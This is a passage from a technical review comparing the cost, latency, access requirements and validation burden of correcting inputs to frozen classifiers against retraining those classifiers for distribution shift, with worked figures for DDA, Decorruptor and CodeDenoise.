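The Decorruptor rows are approximate because they combine times from different GPUs. Even so, including the corrector's own training lowers the break-even point by about four fifths.

The number of retrainings, $m$, depends on the shifts. Gao and colleagues point out that one diffusion model can serve many deployment sites, whereas adapting the classifier requires a new training run for each site. One corrected image can also go to several classifiers that would otherwise each need retraining. But a single training run with broad augmentation may cover several shifts, making $m$ equal to 1. Shifts that the corrector can't fix, such as fog for DDA, shouldn't count towards $m$.

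Tian and colleagues report that CodeDenoise, which corrects program code, took 35.98 hours for all 18 combinations of model and dataset, while fine-tuning took 133.22 hours, nearly four times as long. The time spent on correction grows with the number of inputs. The evaluation data come to about 270,000 inputs, counting each program once for each of the three models. At the reported average of 0.48 seconds per input, one pass over them takes 36 hours, so the 35.98 hours almost certainly cover a single pass and exclude the time needed to train the corrector.

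At that rate, CodeDenoise uses as much time as fine-tuning after about a million inputs, or 55,000 per classifier. The true break-even point is lower, because CodeDenoise also needs a language model fine-tuned for each classifier. That model is trained on all the original training programs that the classifier gets right. This is several times as many programs as Tian and colleagues used to fine-tune the classifier, so training the language model could take longer than fine-tuning the classifier. But CodeDenoise corrected more errors, which may justify the extra time.

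In the same experiments, correcting every program in the defect task took 5.10 hours (0.90 seconds per input), while correcting only the programs that a check flagged took 3.03 hours (0.54 seconds per input). This saved only 41% of the time, although the classifiers were right about 84% of the time, probably because the check has to classify one renamed copy of a program for every variable or other name in it. A faster check would save more time, provided that it flagged the right programs.

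### Deadlines and limited hardware

Total GPU time doesn't matter if the answer comes too late. A retrained classifier with the same architecture answers as fast as the old one, but *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) cites a measurement in which diffusion-based correction was 810 times slower than plain classification.

*Tempora* tests methods under three kinds of time limit. In the strictest, inputs arrive at fixed intervals and the system loses any that it has no time to process. Its score is

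$$U = \alpha\,\bar a,$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of inputs it processes and $\bar a$ its accuracy on them. If plain classification keeps up with the stream and has accuracy $a_0$, a slower method does better only if $\bar a > a_0/\alpha$. A method that misses half the inputs has to double the accuracy.

For DDA with ResNet-50 at severity level 5, $\alpha$ must exceed $18.7/29.7$, or 63%. One GPU that takes 13.5 seconds per image can process that share only if images arrive at least 8.5 seconds apart. The minimum gap is 1.7 seconds with DEIS and 0.08 seconds with Decorruptor's four edits on its faster GPU. Video at 25 frames a second has a gap of only 0.04 seconds, so none of these would be worth using on it if every frame needed its own correction.

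If a system has no time to correct an input, it can send it straight to the frozen classifier instead of dropping it. Accuracy can't fall below the uncorrected level as long as correction helps on average, but the gain may be tiny. If images arrive once per second, DDA on one GPU would correct about 7% of them and raise overall accuracy from 18.7% to 19.5%. Fourteen GPUs could correct every image, but each answer would still take 13.5 seconds.

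The other two limits are softer. In one, each answer loses value as the user waits, as with an app that tags photographs during an upload. In the other, the system can do only a fixed amount of extra computation, as with a battery-powered drone that inspects crops. Sreeram and colleagues compared nine test-time adaptation methods under 16 such settings on each of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. The method that most often had the highest accuracy without a time limit lost in 211 of the 240 timed comparisons. Accuracy in untimed tests is therefore a poor guide to choosing a method for a service with deadlines.

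### When only one route is available

Retraining requires access to the weights. A customer who uses a vendor's model through a web service doesn't have them, so the customer must either ask the vendor to retrain or correct the inputs or predictions. Other users may have the weights but not the training data, for example when a hospital shares a classifier but not its patients' images. The recipient can fine-tune the classifier on its own labelled images, but performance on the source data may then get worse, and the recipient can't test for this without that data.

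Missing training data can also rule out some correction methods. SuperStAR needs clean source images to measure distances from, and DDA needs a diffusion model trained on source data. GDA, AdapterNet and DynTTA need gradients from the classifier, so they don't work with a model that returns only labels or probabilities.

If the vendor charges for each prediction, correction can also raise the bill. DDA submits two versions of each image, which doubles the charge, and DiffAug submits ten. FoCAL submits only the version it chooses, because it scores the candidates with its own networks.

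Correction is impractical when the service has a strict latency limit and the only effective corrector is slow, or when the device lacks the memory to run the corrector. A camera with 4 GB of memory can run a small retrained classifier or a simple filter, but not the diffusion models above in the configurations their developers tested. If only a diffusion model can correct the shift, retraining is the remaining option.

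### Validation after a change

A frozen classifier's earlier test results don't cover a corrector placed in front of it, so the owner has to test the two together. The test should use the same thresholds, batch size and number of denoising steps as the deployed service, because such settings can affect accuracy. The DEIS sampler, for example, changes accuracy as well as speed.

Testing a slow corrector takes a lot of compute. At 13.5 seconds per image, DDA needs about 188 GPU-hours to correct 50,000 validation images, whereas a retrained ResNet-50 can classify them in minutes. Sastry and colleagues needed up to a week on eight GPUs to run DDA on the ImageNet-C and ImageNet test images, and they also needed enough storage to keep the results. Once the corrected images are stored, the owner can test another classifier on them without running DDA again.

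Each route also requires repeated testing. A developer who retrains for every new shift has to validate every new classifier. A corrector can stay the same across shifts, but its owner has to test it on each new shift. If a vendor replaces the model behind a web service, the corrector's earlier test results no longer apply.

If the owner keeps the old system, they can restore the tested classifier at once by switching off the corrector or reloading the old weights. During a trial period, the owner can run the old and new versions side by side and have staff label the inputs that the two classify differently. The trial takes little computing for a retrained classifier, but for a slow corrector it takes as much as full deployment.

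For a regulated product, such as a medical device, the maker must also ask the regulator whether the change needs a new review. A preprocessing step may need one even if the weights are unchanged, because a corrector that removes a lesion from an image can change a diagnosis, just as new weights can.
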